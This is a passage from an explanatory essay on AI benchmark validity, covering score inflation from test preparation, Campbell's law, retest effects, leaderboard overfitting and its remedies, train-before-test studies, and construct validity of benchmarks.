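Reallocation means moving time and effort towards what the test covers. If pupils do badly on simple equations, their teachers should spend more time on equations. But this takes time from other topics, and scores become inflated if those topics are also important parts of the subject. Alignment means matching lessons to official standards and to tests based on them. Many people regard this as a protection against inflation, but Koretz considers it the same thing as reallocation, since a test based on the standards is still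 a small sample of the subject.

Coaching concentrates on small details of the test, such as how to eliminate wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. Unlike reallocation, it can exaggerate what pupils know even about the material on the test. A pupil can get an equation right by elimination without being able to solve it, whereas one who learned 40 words from a leaked list can spell those 40.

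Reading Rockets, an American website on teaching reading, describes a district that relied heavily on drilling test items. There, 83% of pupils correctly answered the multiple-choice question "87 - 24 =", but only 66% could answer "Subtract 24 from 87" without options. Guessing may explain part of the gap. If there were four options and every pupil who couldn't subtract picked one at random, about 75% would have been right. The rest of the gap could come from pupils ruling out wrong options, being familiar with the layout, or both.

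A little coaching can make a score more accurate. Koretz gives the example of young children who have never filled in a machine-readable answer sheet. Without a few minutes' practice, some would lose marks for reasons unrelated to what they know. Base models have a similar problem with exam questions, and some training in answering them lets testers see what a model has already learned. Koretz would judge such training by whether the gains also appear on other measures of the subject and in the real world.

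The problem can arise even with a test that worked well before anyone prepared for it. In *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, Ho and Polikoff (2025) therefore argue that once officials use a test to judge schools, evidence of its validity under low-stakes conditions is not enough. They also report that estimates of how much individual teachers raise scores correlate only weakly between high-stakes and low-stakes tests. Preparation may not be the only reason, since such estimates are imprecise even without it. Still, a ranking of teachers based on a high-stakes test may not hold on another test.

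### Campbell's law

The American psychologist Donald Campbell stated the general problem as a law in the 1970s. The more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and it will also tend to distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Campbell called this a pessimistic law and admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

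In one of his examples, Soviet factories judged by the total weight of their output made their heaviest products, such as the largest nails, while factories judged by the number of items made the smallest nails. Both measures had been useful summaries of production before they became targets.

According to Ho and Polikoff, some teachers concentrate on "bubble kids", the pupils close to a pass mark, because their results are the most likely to change a school's rating. This distorts teaching as well as scores, since pupils far below the mark may get less help.

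Campbell's clearest example was an experiment in Texarkana. Private contractors taught children who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on each child's gain on an achievement test. An outside evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. They argued that everyone had agreed the goal was higher scores on that test. Most people thought teaching the answers was scandalous, but Campbell noted that they disagreed about tutoring children on similar questions from other tests. Training models on imitations of benchmark items raises much the same question.

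Campbell argued that achievement tests could be valuable indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but that they lose that value when scores become the goal of teaching. Developers have a similar incentive to aim at benchmark scores.

### Practice on intelligence tests

People improve on intelligence tests with practice, even though these tests are supposed to be harder to prepare for than school tests because they use unfamiliar puzzles instead of taught material. *Retesting in selection*, a 2007 meta-analysis by John Hausknecht and colleagues, combined 50 studies with 134,436 participants. People who retook a test of cognitive ability scored about 0.26 standard deviations higher. This is a gain of about four points on the usual IQ scale, where one standard deviation is 15 points, and would move an average person to about the 60th percentile.

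The gains were larger when people received coaching or took the identical test again. In an earlier field study, Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr followed 4,726 candidates for law-enforcement jobs who retook identical tests (*Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting*, 2002). Their scores rose at the second attempt and again at the third. Scharfen, Peters and Holling analysed 786 outcomes from 122 studies of up to four attempts and found that the gains levelled off after the third attempt (*Retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, 2018).

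The total score on an intelligence test can't show whether a four-point gain on a second sitting reflects greater intelligence in daily life, though nobody supposes it does. Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues tested this in *Score gains on g-loaded tests* (2007). Intelligence tests usually consist of several subtests, such as vocabulary, puzzles and recall of numbers. People who do well on one tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call the ability that would explain this the general factor, or g. A subtest's g loading is how strongly its scores correlate with g.

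Te Nijenhuis and colleagues combined 64 studies of people who took a set of subtests twice. After corrections for statistical error, the correlation between the subtests' loadings on general ability (g) and the gains in scores was −1.00, so gains were largest where the subtest depended least on g. One might expect the opposite if practice raised general ability. They concluded that the gains did not reflect g.

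This is good evidence that something other than general ability produced much of the improvement, but the correlation cannot show that general ability stayed the same. Suppose a rise in general ability adds 1.6 points to a subtest with a loading of 0.8 and 0.8 points to one with a loading of 0.4. Familiarity with the questions adds another 1 point to the first and 4 points to the second. The subtest with the lower loading then gains 4.8 points and the other gains 2.6, even though general ability has risen.

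Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026), in *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, note that most earlier research looked at general ability scores, often by subtracting one test result from another. They propose studying the retest effect separately for different mental operations. A single total could hide a large gain in one operation and none in another, leaving it unclear what practice teaches.

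### Where models resemble pupils and where they don't

A benchmark, like a school test, samples a much larger domain, and people with a stake in the result can prepare for it. The score does not show whether or how they prepared.

The district study suggests another similarity with benchmarks. The questions on its parallel form were new but of the same kind, as a benchmark's held-out items usually are, and pupils did just as well on them. The inflation appeared only when they took a differently built test. BERT likewise did well on held-out sentence pairs but badly on pairs that researchers had built to depend on grammar.

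Someone who retakes an intelligence test partly remembers some of the puzzles and gains about a quarter of a standard deviation. A model can memorize an entire test set word for word, as ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base evidently did with HumanEval, and could in principle go from failing every item to passing them all. The small gains in people therefore don't show how much memorization could inflate a model's score.

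People also have abilities from before they started preparing. The pupil with the leaked list could already spell 6,000 words, so a teacher can sensibly ask how they would have done without the list. A model's abilities, however, all come from training that its developer designed, and that training has no natural boundary between general education and test preparation. Researchers have to specify which training data they would leave out before they can ask what a model would have scored unprepared.

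This makes the cause of a high score harder to identify, but score inflation can still be defined as the difference between how much the model improved on the benchmark and how much it improved across the domain. Researchers can look for it with a different test, as they did in the district, if they can find one that the developer has not prepared the model for. In 1990, an old commercial test served this purpose because third-grade teachers had stopped using it. But if a model was trained on much of the web, its training data may include more material from an old public benchmark than from a new one.

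The developer also has more control than a teacher. In most school systems, one organisation writes the test, another teaches the pupils and a third may check the results. In Texarkana, an outsider discovered what the contractors had taught. A model's developer, by contrast, chooses the training data, knows which benchmarks buyers will look at and often publishes the scores itself.

In one respect, test preparation may do less harm to models than to pupils. The school day has a fixed length, so an extra hour of test practice in Texas took an hour from something else. Computing budgets are limited too, but a developer can often add practice problems without removing other training data, so the model may not get worse at other tasks. Its score can still be inflated, just as the pupil who learned the word list got an inflated score without forgetting any other words.

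### Tests that cover everything that matters

A common defence of test preparation is that it is harmless if the test covers what people want to know. For example, a learner who practises parking, turning and stopping for a driving test learns to do those things, and hardly anyone would call that cheating.

Koretz accepts that some tests cover everything they are meant to measure, rather than a sample of it. A teacher who wants to know whether a class has learned this week's vocabulary can ask for every word on the list. She draws no conclusion about the pupils' wider vocabulary and is delighted if they all prepared and got most of the words right. Similarly, if a company needs software only to recognise its own 50 product codes, a test of all 50 shows whether the software can do so, however it learned them. In the spelling example, a pupil or a model that learned all 10,000 words would deserve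 a perfect score.

The driving test is a less clear case because it covers only a sample of driving. An examiner sees perhaps half an hour of driving and infers that the learner can cope with other roads, heavier traffic and rain. The inference is reasonable because practice for the test is mostly practice at driving. If examiners always used the same route and instructors taught learners to memorise its turnings, a pass would be much weaker evidence that a learner could drive elsewhere.

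Most benchmarks are more like a driving test than a weekly word list, because they sample a wider ability. Nobody needs a model to answer MMLU's test questions, since the answers are already known. The model's answers matter only as evidence of how it would do on other questions, so training on the test questions is harmless only if the model gets better at those other questions too.

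## The view that benchmarks compare learning methods, not capabilities

Schlangen concluded that a benchmark with its own training set shows how well a method learns from a dataset, not whether a system has an ability. He meant this as a criticism, but some researchers want a benchmark to measure how well methods learn. They regard it as a contest in which all competitors take the same test and may train for it however they like, and the result they trust is the ranking.

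Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, defends this view in a book on benchmarks that Princeton University Press published in October 2026. He finds that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, rather than the evaluation of any single model. He accepts the usual criticisms. In his essay for the institute, he lists several, including that researchers build models that exploit quirks in the data and that results fail to carry over to the real world, and then writes, "All of this is true." According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he believes that AI benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. He wants to explain why they drove so much progress anyway.

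### What researchers learn from a contest

Speech recognition was an early case. In the mid-1980s, American agencies were reluctant to fund artificial intelligence because its researchers had often overpromised. According to *Datasets*, a textbook chapter that Hardt co-wrote, Charles Wayne of the military research agency DARPA proposed stricter evaluation as a remedy. A government laboratory prepared shared collections of recordings, and Wayne judged his programme by how well systems recognised them. One collection, TIMIT, has 6,300 utterances by 630 speakers, with separate training and test sets. Funders could now see whether they were paying for progress. Researchers at first objected to two tests a year, but they were soon testing their own systems every hour.

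The Netflix Prize is a clearer example of a contest that produced knowledge about learning methods. From 2006 to 2009, 5,169 teams competed for $1 million by predicting how Netflix subscribers had rated films. One successful method was matrix factorisation, which describes each film and each viewer by a few numbers inferred from the ratings. One number might correspond to how romantic a film is, and another to how much the viewer likes romance. Researchers had proposed the method for recommending films by 1998, but only the contest's leaderboard showed that it beat the older approach of looking for similar viewers or films. A bookshop could use the method too, although it could not use a model trained on Netflix's subscribers and films.

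Faults such as wrong labels can also matter much less for comparing models than for measuring their true accuracy. Suppose a yes-or-no benchmark lists the wrong answer for a random 10% of its items. A model that is right 90% of the time will score about 82%, and one that is right 80% of the time will score about 74%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still ranks higher. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* says that if the people who label the data are unreliable, it is best for benchmarking to collect only one label per item, presumably because the money is better spent on more items.

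### The statistical guarantee

A test set is a sample, so a model's score on it differs a little from its true accuracy, the share of all items in the domain that the model would get right. To bound this error, statisticians need the test items to be a random sample from the domain and the models to be fixed before anyone sees their test scores.

For one model and n test items, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, puts the chance of an error larger than ε at no more than 2e^(−2nε²). With k models, the chance that at least one of them has so large an error is at most k times that. Setting this total equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test accuracy of every one of the k models is within

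√( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

of its true accuracy. The table gives this margin for δ = 0.05, first for a test of 10,000 items and then for one of 89, the number of tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| Number of models | Margin with 10,000 items | Margin with 89 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 points | 14.4 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 24.4 points |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 points | 31.4 points |

The guarantee depends on the number of models only through its logarithm, so researchers can compare a great many models on one large test set. The number of test items matters much more. For a test as small as Terminal-Bench, the guarantee would be nearly useless even if the tasks were a random sample of command-line work.

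Comparisons between models can be more precise than these margins suggest, because the models are tested on the same items. Suppose two models differ on only 500 of 10,000 items, with one right and the other wrong on each. The other 9,500 items don't affect which model is ahead, and the usual 95% margin for the difference between their scores is about 0.4 points. This is one reason to trust a ranking more than the scores it is based on.

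### What repeated testing does to the guarantee

The guarantee fails once somebody uses test scores to decide which model to build next. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that changing a model after seeing its score makes it depend on the test data. The score can then keep rising while the model gets no better.

A competitor can exploit this without knowing anything about the subject. Suppose the test has 10,000 yes-or-no items, and the competitor submits 1,000 models that each answer at random. Nearly all of them score between 49% and 51%. The competitor keeps the models that scored above 50% and reverses every answer of those that scored below it, so each is now slightly better than chance on these items. A final model that takes a majority vote among all 1,000 will score about 60% on the test but only 50% on new items. This 10-point error is more than four times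 the margin for 1,000 models fixed in advance.

Two groups published remedies in 2015. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) developed a way to reuse a test set safely by adding random noise to what competitors see, which hides the small accidental differences that the random guesser relied on. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), such methods support quadratically more queries than ordinary practice in the worst case. A test set that was reliable for about 100 rounds of adjustment might then be reliable for something like 10,000.

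In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a leaderboard that updates its best score only when a submission improves on the previous best. Someone submitting random guesses would see the same score after almost every attempt and could not tell which models to keep and which to reverse. One version has no settings to adjust, so organisers can use it as is in a real competition.

Statisticians advised researchers to lock test sets in a vault, Hardt writes, but most researchers put them on the internet. Popular benchmarks now get millions of downloads and evaluations. According to the worst-case theory, these test sets should have quickly become worthless.

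Repeated use of the same test set has mostly not led to overfitting. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, which ranks competitors on one secret test set during the competition and on another at the end. A team that had merely adapted to the first set should do clearly worse on the second, but the researchers found little sign of this. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, allowed a similar check. Its standard test set has 10,000 images, but the original was larger, and two researchers later identified the 50,000 unused digits. They found no overfitting when they tested models on these digits, although people had been testing models on the other 10,000 for two decades.

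*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* offers one explanation. If two models get nearly the same items right, testing the second reveals little new about the test set, so testing a thousand similar models leads to much less overfitting than testing a thousand unrelated ones. Blum and Hardt's analysis suggests another explanation, that researchers who build on the current best model and ignore failed attempts already behave somewhat like the Ladder. Neither effect protects a benchmark against someone who sets out to exploit it.

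### New test images for old models

In 2019, Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar built new test sets for two image benchmarks, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. ImageNet's main task is to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, including 118 dog breeds. According to *Datasets*, the researchers followed the original procedure for collecting and labelling images as carefully as they could. They then tested many earlier models on the new images.

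Every model did worse on the new images than on the old ones. A recent model did roughly as well on the new images as a model from five years earlier had done on the old ones. But the order of the models hardly changed. When the researchers plotted old accuracy against new, the points lay close to a straight line.

Every model's score probably fell because the new images differed slightly from the old ones, despite the care taken to match them, rather than because the field had overfitted to the old test images. If overfitting were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, since their developers had been able to learn from more years of test results, but those models kept their lead.

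*Datasets* therefore concludes that a statement such as "the best accuracy for image classification is 95%" has no definite truth value, because the number depends so much on which images are in the test. Relative performance is much more stable. Hardt adds that the ranking of popular models on CIFAR-10, which has tiny images from only ten classes, largely agrees with their ranking on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that resembled ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet.

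This last experiment supports the contest view particularly well. The researchers kept each model's design but discarded the weights it had learned from ImageNet, then trained it from scratch on ImageNot. The ranking that carried over therefore compared learning methods rather than the trained models' capabilities.

Rankings do not always carry over from one benchmark to another, though. *Datasets* gives the example of support vector machines, an older kind of learning method, which were competitive with neural networks on handwritten digits in the 1990s. This was one reason interest in neural networks declined. Neural networks showed a clear advantage only on newer benchmarks such as ImageNet, and the field was slow to recognise it. According to the chapter, nobody understands well how different two datasets can be before a ranking stops holding.

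### What changes with language models

The ImageNet contest was fair because competitors shared a training set, so a better score usually indicated a better method. Developers of language models, however, choose their own training data. A model may come first because its developer had a better method, more computing power or more training data that resembled the test. Hardt compares this to an exam in which a worse student has crammed harder than a better one.

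General models are also tested on many tasks at once, which makes them harder to rank. Suppose a leaderboard ranks two models, A and B, on five tasks, and A wins three of them. A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. Then a weak model, C, is added. It comes last on A's three tasks but second on the other two, behind B and ahead of A. A's average rank falls to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models can reorder the top contenders on popular benchmarks in this way. The problem gets worse as the tasks become more diverse, and voting theory shows that no method of combining rankings avoids every such defect.

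Hardt proposes to correct for unequal practice by giving every model the same practice before the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and a third researcher compare the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. Organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers think a ban on training for benchmarks would be just as hopeless, because outsiders can rarely detect such training.

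### The lead of newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion weights, to see whether newer models were better for the same amount of pretraining compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining. They split the models at November 2023 because developers' reports began at about that time to mention practices such as adding questions and instructions to pretraining text. They estimated compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 8 billion weights and was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 7 × 10²³ operations. Llama 2 70B is far larger but was pretrained on only 2 trillion tokens, which gives a similar total of about 8 × 10²³.

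They compared the two groups on MMLU and on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems that take several steps. To each benchmark they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute and r is the accuracy of random guessing. The equation assumes that more compute makes no difference up to a threshold, c_e. Beyond it, accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, at a rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of a newer model over an older one with the same compute.

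The lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. A reader would naturally conclude from these scores that developers had found much better ways to train a model.

The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 math problems. The older models improved greatly, some from guessing to far above chance, while the newer models gained little. The gap between the groups shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

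The researchers checked whether their fine-tuning happened to favor the older models. On MMLU, they tried five learning rates for each newer model and kept the best, while leaving the older models at the original settings. The gap was still only half a point. Moving the dividing date to September 2023 or January 2024 also made little difference.

Grouping the models by training language instead of date gave a similar result. Models trained on both Chinese and English text led those trained mainly on English by about 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and this lead also disappeared after equal practice. Many of the Chinese-and-English models were from before November 2023, so the pattern is not specific to that date.

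### Reproducing the lead

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to create the same gap on purpose, because its disappearance after fine-tuning does not by itself show what caused it. Using only the older models, they fine-tuned a copy of each of the larger ones on the practice material and left the originals unchanged. The fine-tuned copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. When the researchers then fine-tuned both groups on the practice material, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

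They also trained a program to tell older models from newer ones using only their compute and accuracy. On GSM8K, it was right 73.9% of the time. After the older models were trained for the task, it was right only 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

Another experiment changed the form of the questions. ARC Challenge (no relation to Chollet's ARC) consists of school-level questions, and HellaSwag tests common sense. Both offer four answers per question. Testers normally measure the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question and count the most probable one as its choice, without showing the model a lettered list. In this format the newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in the style of MMLU, with all four answers listed by letter, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag.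 When they converted MMLU to the format without lettered answers, the newer models' lead fell from 6.8 points to an insignificant 0.8.

Most of the newer models' advantage on MMLU therefore came from being better at choosing answer letters, with little sign that they knew more. Leaked test questions are also an unlikely explanation, because a model that had memorised MMLU's answers should have kept some advantage without the letters. Practice on the same general set of multiple-choice questions was enough to remove the newer models' lead on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag.

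The researchers repeated the comparison on five harder benchmarks without adapting the practice material to them. The table shows the lead in percentage points and the remaining gap.

| Benchmark | Lead of newer models as released | Gap after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, lettered answers | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, lettered answers | 11.4 | 0.9 |
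| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The gap stayed significant on MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5. MMLU Pro has ten possible answers per question, and the models had mostly practised on questions with four. When the researchers cut the questions to four answers, the remaining gap fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. This suggests that poorly matched practice caused part of the gap, but some of the newer models' lead on these two benchmarks may well be real.

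The method assumes that practice eventually stops helping, so a model that has already had plenty gains nothing from more. The results fit this assumption, because the newer models barely improved with fine-tuning. Models with more pretraining compute still scored higher after fine-tuning, so it did not simply make all the models equal.

The mathematical result is harder to interpret, because after training on 600,000 worked problems the older models may have become better at mathematics and not just at the test. The experiment shows that the newer models' lead came mostly from this kind of practice, but whether the practice also improved their mathematical ability depends on how well they do on other mathematics.

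### Families of models and sudden new abilities

Differences in how much models train on test-like material also distort comparisons between developers. Before the extra fine-tuning, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better for their compute than Meta's Llama 2 or the research models called Pythia. Qwen 1.5's developers had included instruction data in pretraining, while Pythia's training text probably contained little that resembled the tests. Pythia models of every size did no better than chance, so making them larger seemed pointless. After all three families received the same fine-tuning, their scores followed much the same trend with compute, and none was superior. By the researchers' measure, the improvement since November 2023 in performance for a given amount of compute shrank to about a sixth of its earlier size.

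The same mechanism affects claims of emergence, which is when language models suddenly acquire abilities at a certain size. On MMLU, small models score around chance, and accuracy begins to climb sharply beyond some amount of compute. If the ability itself appeared this suddenly, nobody could predict from small models what larger ones would be able to do.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models at several points during fine-tuning. Without practice questions, MMLU scores began to rise at around 10²² operations, about the compute used to train the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model. After 64,000 practice questions, they began to rise at around 6 × 10²⁰, about the compute used to train the 410-million-weight model. A straight line on a logarithmic scale accounted for 63% of the variation in scores before practice and 95% afterwards.

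An earlier explanation of emergence was that accuracy gives no credit for a nearly right answer, so gradual progress can look sudden. But the jump on MMLU remained under a metric that gives credit for the probability a model assigns to the right answer. At least on this benchmark, much of the apparently sudden ability was the ability to answer in the required format. The smaller models already had some of the knowledge but could not show it.

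### Training every model before the test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied equal preparation much more widely in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They took 61 models from six families, none with more than 14 billion weights, and 24 benchmarks that came with training data. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on up to 50,000 of its training examples and then ranked the models on its test set, which required 1,464 fine-tuned models in total.

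The study used Kendall's τ to measure how closely two benchmarks agreed in ranking models. This statistic is the share of model pairs that the two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated ones have a τ of about 0. For the models as released, the average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks ranked roughly a quarter of model pairs in opposite orders. After equal preparation, the average τ was 0.76, and that share fell to about an eighth.

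Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, had looked like an outlier, but its average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Even the two mathematical benchmarks had agreed only moderately, with a τ of 0.55, which rose to 0.84.

Heavy fine-tuning might impose an artificial order on the models. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted ordinary text from 2025, which was too recent for any of them to have trained on. For base models, rankings on this measure before fine-tuning agreed well with benchmark rankings afterward, with an average τ of 0.78, so the order was already there, at least among these models. The agreement was much weaker, at 0.51, for instruction-tuned models, which have been trained to follow requests.

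A single statistical factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores after the models had equal preparation, up from 70% before. It resembles the general factor that psychologists find in intelligence tests, but it also rises with pretraining compute. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion weights, so much of the factor may reflect their size and how long they trained.

This is the best evidence so far that the contest view can hold for language models, though some of the conditions were favourable. Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Equal preparation may work badly in exactly those cases. Nearly all the remaining benchmarks use multiple choice, and none involves an agent working for hours on a task. The models also varied widely in size, which makes it easier for rankings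 to agree. Their sizes were the same before fine-tuning, so this does not explain why agreement improved, but rankings of closely matched models would probably agree less.

### Potential and performance

Zhang and colleagues call what they measure "potential". A model's score after equal preparation shows how well it can do a task once it has been trained for that task. A company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own legal documents needs to know this, but it matters less to someone who asks a chatbot a question. The Pythia models had as much potential relative to their training compute as the Llama 2 models, but as released they could not beat random guessing on MMLU, so they would not have helped a user with questions like those.

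Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend publishing both kinds of result. But publishing both gives up part of a benchmark's original appeal, which was settling a comparison with one ranking. If model A leads as released and model B leads after preparation, which is better depends on what the buyer intends to do with the model.

Equal preparation is also impossible in many comparisons that people care about. Some commercial providers do not make it easy for outsiders to fine-tune their models. Zhang and colleagues reply that the problem is then with the provider. They may be right about how companies should behave, but a journalist or regulator still has to compare the closed models as they are. Many newer benchmarks also come without training data to use for fine-tuning. Computing time is another obstacle. In the study of 56 models, fine-tuning took about 10,000 hours of processor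 time and testing only 400. Zhang and colleagues hope to offset some of that time by running fewer benchmarks, since one ranking would predict the others.

The same fine-tuning can help some models and harm others. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that their standard settings made Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and several others worse, so they had to use a lower learning rate for those models. Testers who want to prepare models equally have to decide whether to use the same data and settings for all of them or whatever suits each one best. That choice could change the ranking of models with similar scores.

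### How good the winner is

The view that benchmarks compare learning methods, not capabilities, is weakest when people need to know how much a system can do. A ranking has a top model even if all the models are bad, and it would stay the same if every model doubled its accuracy. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. A hospital that wants software to find tumours on X-rays needs to know how many tumours the best product misses, because it may decide not to buy any of them.

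Hardt's own evidence suggests that benchmark scores can't easily fill this gap. If accuracy can fall by the equivalent of five years' progress on a careful copy of the same test, a benchmark score of 95% is weak evidence of accuracy in a particular hospital. On the contest view, the hospital can use benchmark rankings to choose which methods to try first, but it would still have to test them on its own patients.

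This answer is workable for many narrow uses. The blog post *train test split* (2025) disputes the claim that performance on new data is "not predictable from benchmarking". It notes that many teams outside universities keep adding fresh data to the test set and move the old data into training. It argues that the score can be an excellent predictor if the test closely matches the conditions in which the model will work. The hospital could update its test set this way with each month's X-rays.

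The approach requires a fair sample of the work a model will do, which is much harder to collect for a general language model. People may use the same model to draft a contract and to explain a diagnosis, and nobody has a list of everything they will ask of it. Anyone who claims that such a model can reason, or that it knows medicine, has to justify generalizing from the test items to a much wider range of tasks.

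## The view that a benchmark can be validated like a psychological test

Psychologists cannot observe traits such as intelligence or extraversion directly, so they have to justify inferring them from test scores by collecting evidence that the scores support that interpretation. Some researchers want to validate benchmarks the same way. In their view, a score can support a claim about a model's capability if people gather evidence for that claim, whatever material the model learned from.

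The professional standards for educational and psychological testing define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a particular use. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) applies these standards to benchmarks. Under this definition, validity is a property of an interpretation, not of a test. For example, MMLU's law questions might support the claim that a model knows a good deal of American law without supporting the claim that it can advise a client.

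On this view, a benchmark score can be informative even if the system trained for the test. Medical students prepare hard for their licensing exams, and hospitals still rely on the results. Training on similar tasks could explain a model's high score, and researchers can test that explanation against the alternative that the model has the capability.

### From a score to a claim

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka write the logic of this view as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models, A is a set of further assumptions and I is the conclusion. A score alone implies very little, so researchers should state the conclusion they want, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against each, and limit the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The table shows how the assumptions change as the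 claim becomes more ambitious.

| Claim | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| The model would score the same on new items from the same source | The test items are independent of the model, form a random sample and are numerous enough |
| It would score the same on other benchmarks of the task | Performance holds up across related problems and data, and the metric is informative about other metrics |
| It can do the task in general | The items capture the task and its varieties, and the metric rewards doing it well |
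| People should act on the score, for example by buying the model | The decision rule reflects what they want, is fair to different groups and has no bad side effects |

Each claim depends on the ones above it. Training on test items weakens the first claim, because the items are then no longer independent of the model. Freiesleben and Zezulka do not think this automatically invalidates the later claims, since weaker assumptions are sometimes enough. For ImageNet, they accept claims about how models rank, but not about how often a model will be right.

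They also find faults in ImageNet that are unrelated to training. Its usual metric counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five guesses. A model shown a picture of a miniature schnauzer can therefore guess that breed, a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan, and still be scored as correct.

Keeping the test data secret does not make a strong claim valid either. In a 2017 contest, 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of American 15-year-olds had turned out, using years of interviews with their families. The organisers scored the predictions against survey results that nobody else had seen. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for predicting material hardship was 0.23. Freiesleben and Zezulka think this is not enough to conclude that such outcomes are unpredictable, because the data covered only 4,242 families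 and left out things that mattered. Later interviews showed, for instance, that one girl had better grades than predicted because of strong support from outside her immediate family.

### Four kinds of evidence

Construct validity needs several kinds of evidence, and a benchmark can do well on one and badly on another.

Content evidence concerns whether the items cover the important parts of a capability and exclude what is irrelevant. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition that developers use as a benchmark. Competitors may not use calculators, so the problems have numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a model can handle the large, awkward numbers in a company's accounts. The mix of items also matters. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry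 questions, as Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) note in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*. A simple average therefore gives law nearly six times the weight of chemistry, though nobody has argued that law is a better sign of general intelligence.

Convergent evidence comes from agreement with other tests of the same capability. Two GLUE tasks, MNLI and QNLI, both test whether one text supports another. But in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found that the scores of 60 models on these tasks fell into different statistical groups. They suggest that QNLI requires finer distinctions. Anyone reporting a single ability to judge implication would have to account for this difference.

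Discriminant evidence shows that a score does not depend on abilities the test isn't meant to measure. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) examined civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning. The questions also made considerable demands on nearly every other ability the researchers rated. A model could fail them because it lacked knowledge or misread the text, even if its logic was sound.

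Predictive evidence shows that a score forecasts something people care about. DeepSeek-R1 averages 79.8% on AIME, but Zhou and colleagues note that this average doesn't predict which problems the model will solve, and that it poorly predicts performance on other mathematics benchmarks. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue that the choice of which outcomes a test should predict depends on people's values, in benchmarks as in IQ tests. For example, a benchmark for medical chatbots might predict correct diagnoses well but patients' trust badly, and statistics can't settle which matters more.

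### Equal ability and unequal chances

Test theory can state exactly what goes wrong when a developer trains a model on a benchmark. Comparing scores requires measurement invariance, which means that a test-taker's chance on an item depends only on the ability in question and not on the group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues give the formal definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the response to the items, ξ is the ability, g is the group and F is the distribution of responses. If the groups are prepared and unprepared models, two models of equal ability should have the same chance of answering each item correctly.

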